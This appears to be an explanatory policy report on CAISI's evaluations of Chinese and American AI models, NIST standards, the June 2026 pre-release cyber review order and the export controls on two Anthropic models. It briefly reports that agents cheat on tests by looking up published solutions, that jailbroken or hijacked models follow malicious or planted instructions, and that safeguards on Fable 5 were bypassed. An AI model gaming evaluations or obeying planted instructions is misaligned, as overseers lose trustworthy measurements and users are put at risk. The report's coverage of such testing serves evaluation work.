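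Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers can be marked. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* counts two of them as "held-out", meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the questions. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's own private test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The cyber benchmark had 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. For the cyber and software tasks, CAISI gave each model the same agent software and a fixed token budget, since a model that works longer usually solves more.

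| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
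| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

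p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

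CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight. Otherwise, the three mathematics contests would have received a third of the weight, even though they hardly separated the models, which all scored at least 90% on them. The combined scores have margins of error of plus or minus 28 points for DeepSeek V4 and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. These ranges overlap, so the evaluation does not clearly show which model is more capable.

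CAISI estimated from the combined scores that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests had put it close to models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which is a good safeguard against picking tests to suit a conclusion. But DeepSeek V4 lost most of its ground on the cyber challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. CAISI built the first two itself, outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated the cyber score from only part of the challenges. A different reasonable choice of tests could have produced a noticeably longer or shorter gap.

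CAISI compared what it cost to run DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

### Other Chinese models

In its first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow hostile instructions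 planted in their tasks.

Lutnick presented this evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Later results gave less support to that claim. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also noted that more Chinese companies were joining the leading open-weight developers.

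In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. One test, ExploitBench, measures how many stages a model completes in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST, and beat GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June.

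The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network in a series of steps ending with data theft. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, the trade site TechInformed reported. The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the gap in ability between Kimi K3 and the American models was larger than the gap in steps. The institutes still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses without further help if given instructions and access to the network. According to Khanna's letter, they also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

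In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, but warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026). CAISI can report a weakness in an American model before release, and the developer can fix it. But once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and CAISI can only warn potential users and help the government prepare.

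### Limits on publication

In early June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new order on pre-release review. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised its story. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on June 26, arguing that published findings help researchers improve their own tests and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House and only copied in Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI.

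The pause was short, at least for foreign models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and its work on Kimi K3 soon after, and it later assessed GLM-5.3. But Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had specifically asked for that research. He asked Lutnick to explain the change by September 1.

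CAISI has published much less about American models than about Chinese ones. Its recent public assessments on NIST's news page, such as one that covers how easily GLM-5.2 can be jailbroken, all concern Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. The British and American institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024. The findings from most of CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are not public.

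### Measurements, guidelines and standards

CAISI has "standards" in its name, but a test result only measures how one model performed under certain conditions. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on PortBench, but that score does not establish what a developer should do or whether 44% is acceptable to a customer. A guideline recommends a way of working, such as retesting a model after each major change. A technical standard sets out agreed requirements or methods in enough detail for different organisations to apply them in the same way and, often, for an auditor to check that they have.

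Most American technical standards come from private organisations. Engineers, companies, academics and government staff write them in committees, and companies then decide whether to use them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits many of the organisations that run these committees. It also represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies.

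Congress made this system the basis of federal policy in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The law requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless using those standards would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that chooses a government-only standard must explain the choice to OMB. NIST coordinates the policy across government, and its staff sit on many of the standards committees.

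OMB's Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the law and what counts as a voluntary consensus body. Anyone with an interest must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate. The body must follow fair, documented procedures, give participants time to review drafts, and let them appeal. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, reached after the body has considered every objection.

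ISO develops AI standards in a committee it shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical technology. A national body or another authorised group proposes a standard, and if enough members support it, experts write a draft and revise it in response to comments. National bodies then vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A further vote may follow before publication, and the process commonly takes about three years.

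The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. Auditors can certify a company against it. It does not set a maximum level of hacking ability for a model.

A voluntary standard becomes compulsory when a law, regulation or contract requires people to follow it. NIST can also write standards that bind federal agencies, as it has for encryption, but these generally do not bind private AI developers. If Congress or a regulator wanted to require a particular test before a model's release, it could cite a consensus standard, but CAISI's evaluations do not yet provide one.

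### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline that Congress asked for in a law it passed at the start of 2021. NIST published it in January 2023 after about 18 months of workshops and public comment.

The framework sorts the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted a chatbot to answer patients' questions would first decide who was responsible for it and who could switch it off (govern). It would then work out who would use the chatbot and how a wrong answer could hurt them (map), test how often it gave dangerous advice (measure), and decide whether to fix, restrict or drop it (manage). The hospital would repeat these steps for as long as it used the chatbot.

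NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework does not set a passing score. It lets each organization using it, such as a hospital, decide how many wrong answers to tolerate, which makes it flexible but hard to enforce. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, as Biden's order required. The supplement covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the framework.

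The framework can also matter legally. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the generative AI supplement or a similar recognised framework. Texas doesn't require companies to adopt the framework, but those under investigation there now have a good reason to show that they did.

### New guidance on evaluations and agents

Since the start of 2025, NIST and CAISI have written more about how to test and secure AI systems. In January 2025, before the change of name, the institute issued a second draft of guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of powerful models. Two later reports deal with testing and monitoring:

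- NIST AI 800-3 advises evaluators to state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. A model's score on 200 chosen questions differs from its likely score on all the questions of that type that someone might ask, and evaluators who confuse the two can badly understate their uncertainty.
- NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a review of research to describe how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and where they have trouble doing so.

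Agents have needed separate work because their actions can cause harm even if nothing they write is offensive or false. In early 2026 CAISI asked the public for information on securing agents and announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to encourage industry to develop standards. CAISI wants agents to act securely on users' behalf and to work with one another across companies' systems.

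Agents can also cheat on tests, a problem CAISI has covered in a research post. For example, an agent may look up a published solution online instead of solving the task, and a careless evaluator would mistake this for skill. Evaluators can limit internet access and read the agent's logs, but reading the logs takes time when a model has attempted hundreds of long tasks.

In late 2026 the renamed center published recommended practices to prepare for incidents during AI training and evaluation. It also asked for comments on a draft guide to "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. Such a study could show whether a chatbot helps a novice with laboratory work, which a quiz cannot. The comment period runs until February 22, 2027.

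### Open standards and confidential tests

Standards bodies work in the open so that companies and governments will trust and use their standards, but testers often need secrecy. If CAISI published every PortBench task, developers could train models on them and the scores would soon mean little. A detailed report on an unreleased model could expose trade secrets or an unfixed flaw, and publishing a biological weapons test might reveal dangerous knowledge.

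Testing and standards also run on different timetables. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month that Moonshot released it. An international standard that takes three years to develop would come out in June 2028 if it had been proposed on the day Lutnick renamed the institute, and by then developers would have replaced their models several times. A slow process can still produce useful rules for things that change slowly, such as how to report a margin of error, but it is poorly suited to choosing the cyber tasks used to test a model due out next month.

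One partial solution is to standardise the test method but keep the questions secret. A standard could require evaluators to fix their benchmarks in advance, give every model the same budget, check for cheating and report uncertainty in a set way. CAISI did much of this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. NIST has also tried to speed up the early stages of standards work by writing "zero drafts" with public input and giving them to a standards body as a starting point. The body must still follow its own consensus process.

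Even with a common testing method, someone would still have to decide who can see the results. Companies may share more with CAISI if it keeps their information secret, but then other researchers cannot check its work, and a standards committee cannot judge whether its methods should be used more widely. Moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House could make this problem harder to solve. Although they would be closer to the people deciding what to do about a dangerous model, they would be further from the NIST staff who have to persuade companies and foreign standards bodies that American test methods are technically sound and politically neutral.

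## The June 2026 order on pre-release review

CAISI tests unreleased models under separate agreements with each developer. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that added another voluntary process, for models with unusual hacking ability. The NSA decides which models qualify, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises. Trump had called off a signing ceremony for almost the same text on May 21.

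### Mythos and the "FDA drug" comparison

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mythos found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). OpenAI soon offered a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to its own restricted group.

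Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss Mythos. The administration was not well prepared for a surge of newly found flaws. It had made large cuts to CISA's budget and staff, as Axios noted.

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, so the comparison implied that companies would need a licence to release such models. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down the comparison inside the administration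 (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and still had influence with him, objected to the whole approach. He expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American developers. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were also fighting over which of them would evaluate models.

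### The cancelled signing

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

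Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied killing the order, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. Sacks had attended official briefings earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that such testing could become a licensing system in practice, according to Fortune (2026). The industry was divided, and SiliconANGLE (2026) listed OpenAI among the order's supporters. Trump's allies were also divided. A few days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing compulsory.

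Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes a weekend of work followed by a White House meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. Trump approved a shorter review period on Monday night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order that day without a ceremony.

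### What changed between the draft and the order

Reporters gave conflicting accounts of what Trump rejected in May. Readers can now check these accounts against the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full.

| Point | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
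| Clause ruling out licensing | Present | Present, in identical words |
| Official who makes the determination on covered models | NSA director | NSA director |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |

The remaining differences are minor changes in wording, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concluded that the length of the access period was the only substantive change. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two texts nearly identical.

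The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly described the earlier proposal as mandatory testing. Axios and SiliconANGLE had reported a minimum of 90 days, but the leaked text sets 90 days as the maximum. It has no minimum, so it does not support a range of 14 to 90 days either. Some of these accounts may describe earlier versions, since officials circulated drafts and summaries for several days before the ceremony.

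The clause against licensing caused similar confusion. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* listed it among the features of a weaker, revised order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause, and that Sacks had kept the process voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. If so, they had won both points before May 21, because the draft Trump refused to sign already contained the clause and made the process voluntary.

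The shorter period makes a practical difference. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model went through a full 90-day review, the government would have about six under review at any time. With 30-day reviews, it would have about two. The order is meant for only the most capable models, so the real numbers should be lower.

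### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, gives three departments 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the review process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST).

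Section 3(a) requires the three departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no numerical threshold, such as the count of training operations in Biden's 2023 order, and does not describe the tests. It also does not specify whether the threshold is classified, but by August officials were treating it as classified, according to The Next Web. The departments are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

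The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Because NIST is not on this second list, the NSA director need not ask its staff about the result, though they can advise on how to build the benchmark.

It is unclear what the director determines. The preceding sentence is about where to set the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to that. In his June letter about CAISI's publications, Senator Budd took it to cover when agencies share assessments with developers. In August, Defense One (2026) described the director's job as deciding which systems meet the threshold. That is the most natural way to run the process, since somebody has to decide whether each model meets it.

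Section 3(b) requires the departments to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The framework must let a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The partners are meant to promote secure innovation and make critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, safer from attack. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against misuse by its own staff.

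The access period lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and the WIRED account, shortened this to 30 days before public release. But developers such as Anthropic may keep a model with selected partners for months, and the order sets no limit on that stage, so officials could see a model long before the public does. The order's wording also does not fit a developer that plans to release a model directly to everyone, because there would be no partner release date to count back from.

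Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building or releasing a new model. An agency therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority to block a release.

The clause applies only to "this section", and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give agencies. Commerce can still require export licences, for example, and purchasing agencies can still set conditions in their contracts. Congress could also pass a law making the review compulsory.

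### A model's path through the review

Suppose that a company called Northlake has trained a model called Heron, which is much better at hacking than anything the company has built before. Northlake plans to give Heron to ten banks and power companies on October 31 and to the public on December 1. Under the order, its autumn might go like this:

- **September 14.** Northlake's own tests show that Heron can turn newly discovered flaws into working attacks. The company asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. If it does not ask, the order gives no agency a way to start a review.
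- **September 15 to 30.** The NSA compares Heron's abilities with the classified threshold, and its director consults the other officials. The order sets no deadline for an answer. If Heron falls below the threshold, Northlake can leave the process and release the model as it likes.
- **October 1.** Heron is above the threshold, so Northlake gives the government access, 30 days before the partners get it. It could offer ten days instead, since 30 is only the maximum.
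- **October 9.** Officials use Heron to search common software and find a serious flaw in a program that many hospitals run. They can pass it to the new vulnerability clearinghouse, which can work with the program's maker on a patch.
- **October 20.** Northlake and the officials settle the list of partners. The officials suggest adding a water company.
- **October 31.** The partners receive Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
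- **December 1.** Northlake releases Heron to the public, 61 days after the government first got access.

The second half of September is awkward because the order provides for government access to *covered* models, but the NSA can hardly tell whether Heron is covered without testing it or relying on Northlake's results. The order does not settle whether this earlier testing counts towards the 30 days. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", so companies might do the first screening themselves, but only with staff who have security clearances or with an unclassified version of the tests.

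If officials decided as late as October 28 that Heron was too dangerous to release, they could explain their concerns to Northlake and ask for more time, but Northlake could refuse without violating the order. The officials would then have to find another law that let them intervene, or hope that the company valued its relationship with the government more than its release date.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

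Section 2 of the order deals with defending computer systems. It mostly instructs the government itself, for example to hire more cybersecurity specialists and issue CISA directives to protect civilian agencies' networks. CISA must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered frontier models.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws so that teams do not keep scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which ones to patch first. Davis Wright Tremaine likened the clearinghouse to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos to find flaws so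 that software makers could fix them before they became public.

The order required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse by July 2. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, and wrote that it had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws. The White House did not say when work started, so the Treasury may have met the deadline or missed it by a few days. Either way, starting within six weeks was quick for a project involving several departments and private companies.

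The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials worked with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on a platform where outsiders can report flaws they have found with AI. The government also plans to look for flaws itself with commercial models, including Mythos. Much of the effort concerns open-source software, which companies build into their own products, often without recording it. When attackers exploited a flaw in the open-source logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected systems.

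The Treasury's leading role puzzled people in the industry because CISA and NIST normally handle software flaws. One industry source asked Axios in May what expertise the Treasury had in the subject. According to CSIS, the Treasury got the role because the government was especially worried about banks and Bessent had already taken charge of talks with AI developers. That makes some sense for the financial sector, but the Treasury has less obvious standing with hospitals or with volunteers who maintain free software.

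Gold Eagle cannot make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive reports or how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's existing programmes. A list of serious, unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That could still be valuable, because AI models can now find flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them.

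### From NIST to the NSA

The NSA already had a role in model testing under Biden's 2024 memorandum, which directed it to develop classified tests of hacking ability. But developers' main contact was the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Trump's June 2026 order gives the NSA director the central decision. CAISI keeps its own agreements, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to have a meaningful role in the new reviews because much of the government's technical expertise is there.

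The main gain from having the NSA test models is that it can use knowledge NIST cannot use in its unclassified tests. The NSA studies how foreign governments break into networks and which systems they target. It could test whether a model can repeat an attack unknown to the public, or break into a copy of a real defence network. Success at either would be stronger evidence that a model could harm a well-defended target than a high score on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges. The NSA can also judge whether a model adds anything to what hostile governments can already do. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who criticised much of Trump's record on cybersecurity, praised the choice of the NSA for classified testing.

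Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the questions, but CAISI already gets that benefit from PortBench without classifying it.

The most serious loss is in scope. Biden's 2023 order covered weapons risks as well as hacking, but the 2026 order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks if a developer agrees, but such a model would not get the new process's government access period or its help in choosing trusted partners.

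Görgen objects mainly to secrecy. He contrasts the FDA, whose rules go through public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court, with intelligence agencies, which classify their work by default and answer mostly to congressional committees. His claim that these agencies' proceedings are exempt from freedom of information requests is slightly overstated. The law applies to the NSA, but the agency can withhold classified material and most details of its activities, so a request for its test results would probably fail.

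CAISI has not published most of its findings on unreleased American models either, so the public has lost fewer reports than Görgen's argument suggests. It has, however, lost the chance to examine the testing method. Outside researchers could criticise how CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, but they cannot do this with a classified test, and a standards committee cannot turn a classified test into a common method for the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the government could also widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), written four months after the signing, called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

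The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws helps with both. Görgen worries that the agency will understand a model's abilities, and build them into its own operations, before anyone else can use it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access. Both views are reasonable and compatible. The government needs to know what a powerful hacking model can do, but the NSA may not always want the flaws it finds to be repaired. A separate White House process decides which flaws the government discloses.

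There are already signs of disagreement about how many models the NSA should see. At the signing, Sacks wrote that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to each new version of an existing model. By late August, a top NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not disclose which companies were taking part. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the process covers among the questions the administration had not publicly answered.

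### Supporters and critics at the signing

The White House presented the order as a balance between innovation and security, in contrast to what it called Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because he thought companies could now comply without delaying releases. Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step and offered to help carry it out. WIRED reported that the order cleared the way for Bessent to explore talks with China on a similar framework, which had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy.

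Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a broader case for the draft in May. They accepted that a review takes time, that a secret benchmark gives officials some power to favour certain companies, and that a voluntary programme can become compulsory. But they thought the alternative was worse. Without an agreed process, the government would still seek access to powerful models, but through private contacts and on terms that changed from case to case. After a major AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under pressure might improvise something much harsher.

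Critics who wanted more regulation thought the order too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". CSIS doubted that it would change much, since the leading developers were already letting CAISI test their models before release. On this view, the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. That is a fair description of the testing, but it may underrate the part about trusted partners, which CAISI's agreements do not appear to cover.

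Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite complaint. He saw a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and expected officials to use such an open-ended order to influence other aspects of AI, including what models will write. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly wondered whether the government would use its early access to extract concessions from developers.

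Some who were glad that Trump had avoided licensing shared part of this concern. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported testing but warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons. Warner promised to watch for attempts to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was a recent example, and the order does little to prevent another. Officials do not have to publish their reasons for designating a model or rejecting a proposed partner, and a company that suspects unfair treatment cannot sue under the order itself.

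## The June 2026 export-control directive against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, his administration used a compulsory power against two models that were already in use. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions 18 days later.

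### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Government staff helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

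Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Officials phoned Anthropic about the problem on Friday, June 12. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and Anthropic shut off both models within hours.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting with them at the Commerce Department on Monday. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions.

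On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

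| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Organisations on Lutnick's list, once Anthropic had reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply any of them.

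### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Many of these controls apply to items on public lists. BIS can also privately inform one company, through an "is-informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule.

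Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often come before a broader, public restriction. A company that receives one can apply for a licence, so the letter is not formally a ban, but the company must stop the exports until it has the licence. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

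If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". For example, a Texas chip company that shows controlled designs to a visiting Indian engineer makes a deemed export to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

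Lutnick's letter covered both exports and deemed exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reported that the letter applied "until further notice" and barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because foreign nationals in the United States would still have had access. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and could not check their nationality in real time. Because a mistake could have brought penalties, the only safe way to comply that evening was to cut off all users, including Americans.

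A rule about foreigners thus led to the withdrawal of an AI model from the American market, which no statute clearly lets Commerce order. Officials may not have planned it that way, but a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company earlier that day to take Fable 5 down, so the result was the one they wanted.

The order also cut off friendly governments' access to the models. The British AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

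### Whether using a model is an export

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. The closest precedent for models was a January 2025 Biden administration rule that put some model weights on the control list. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

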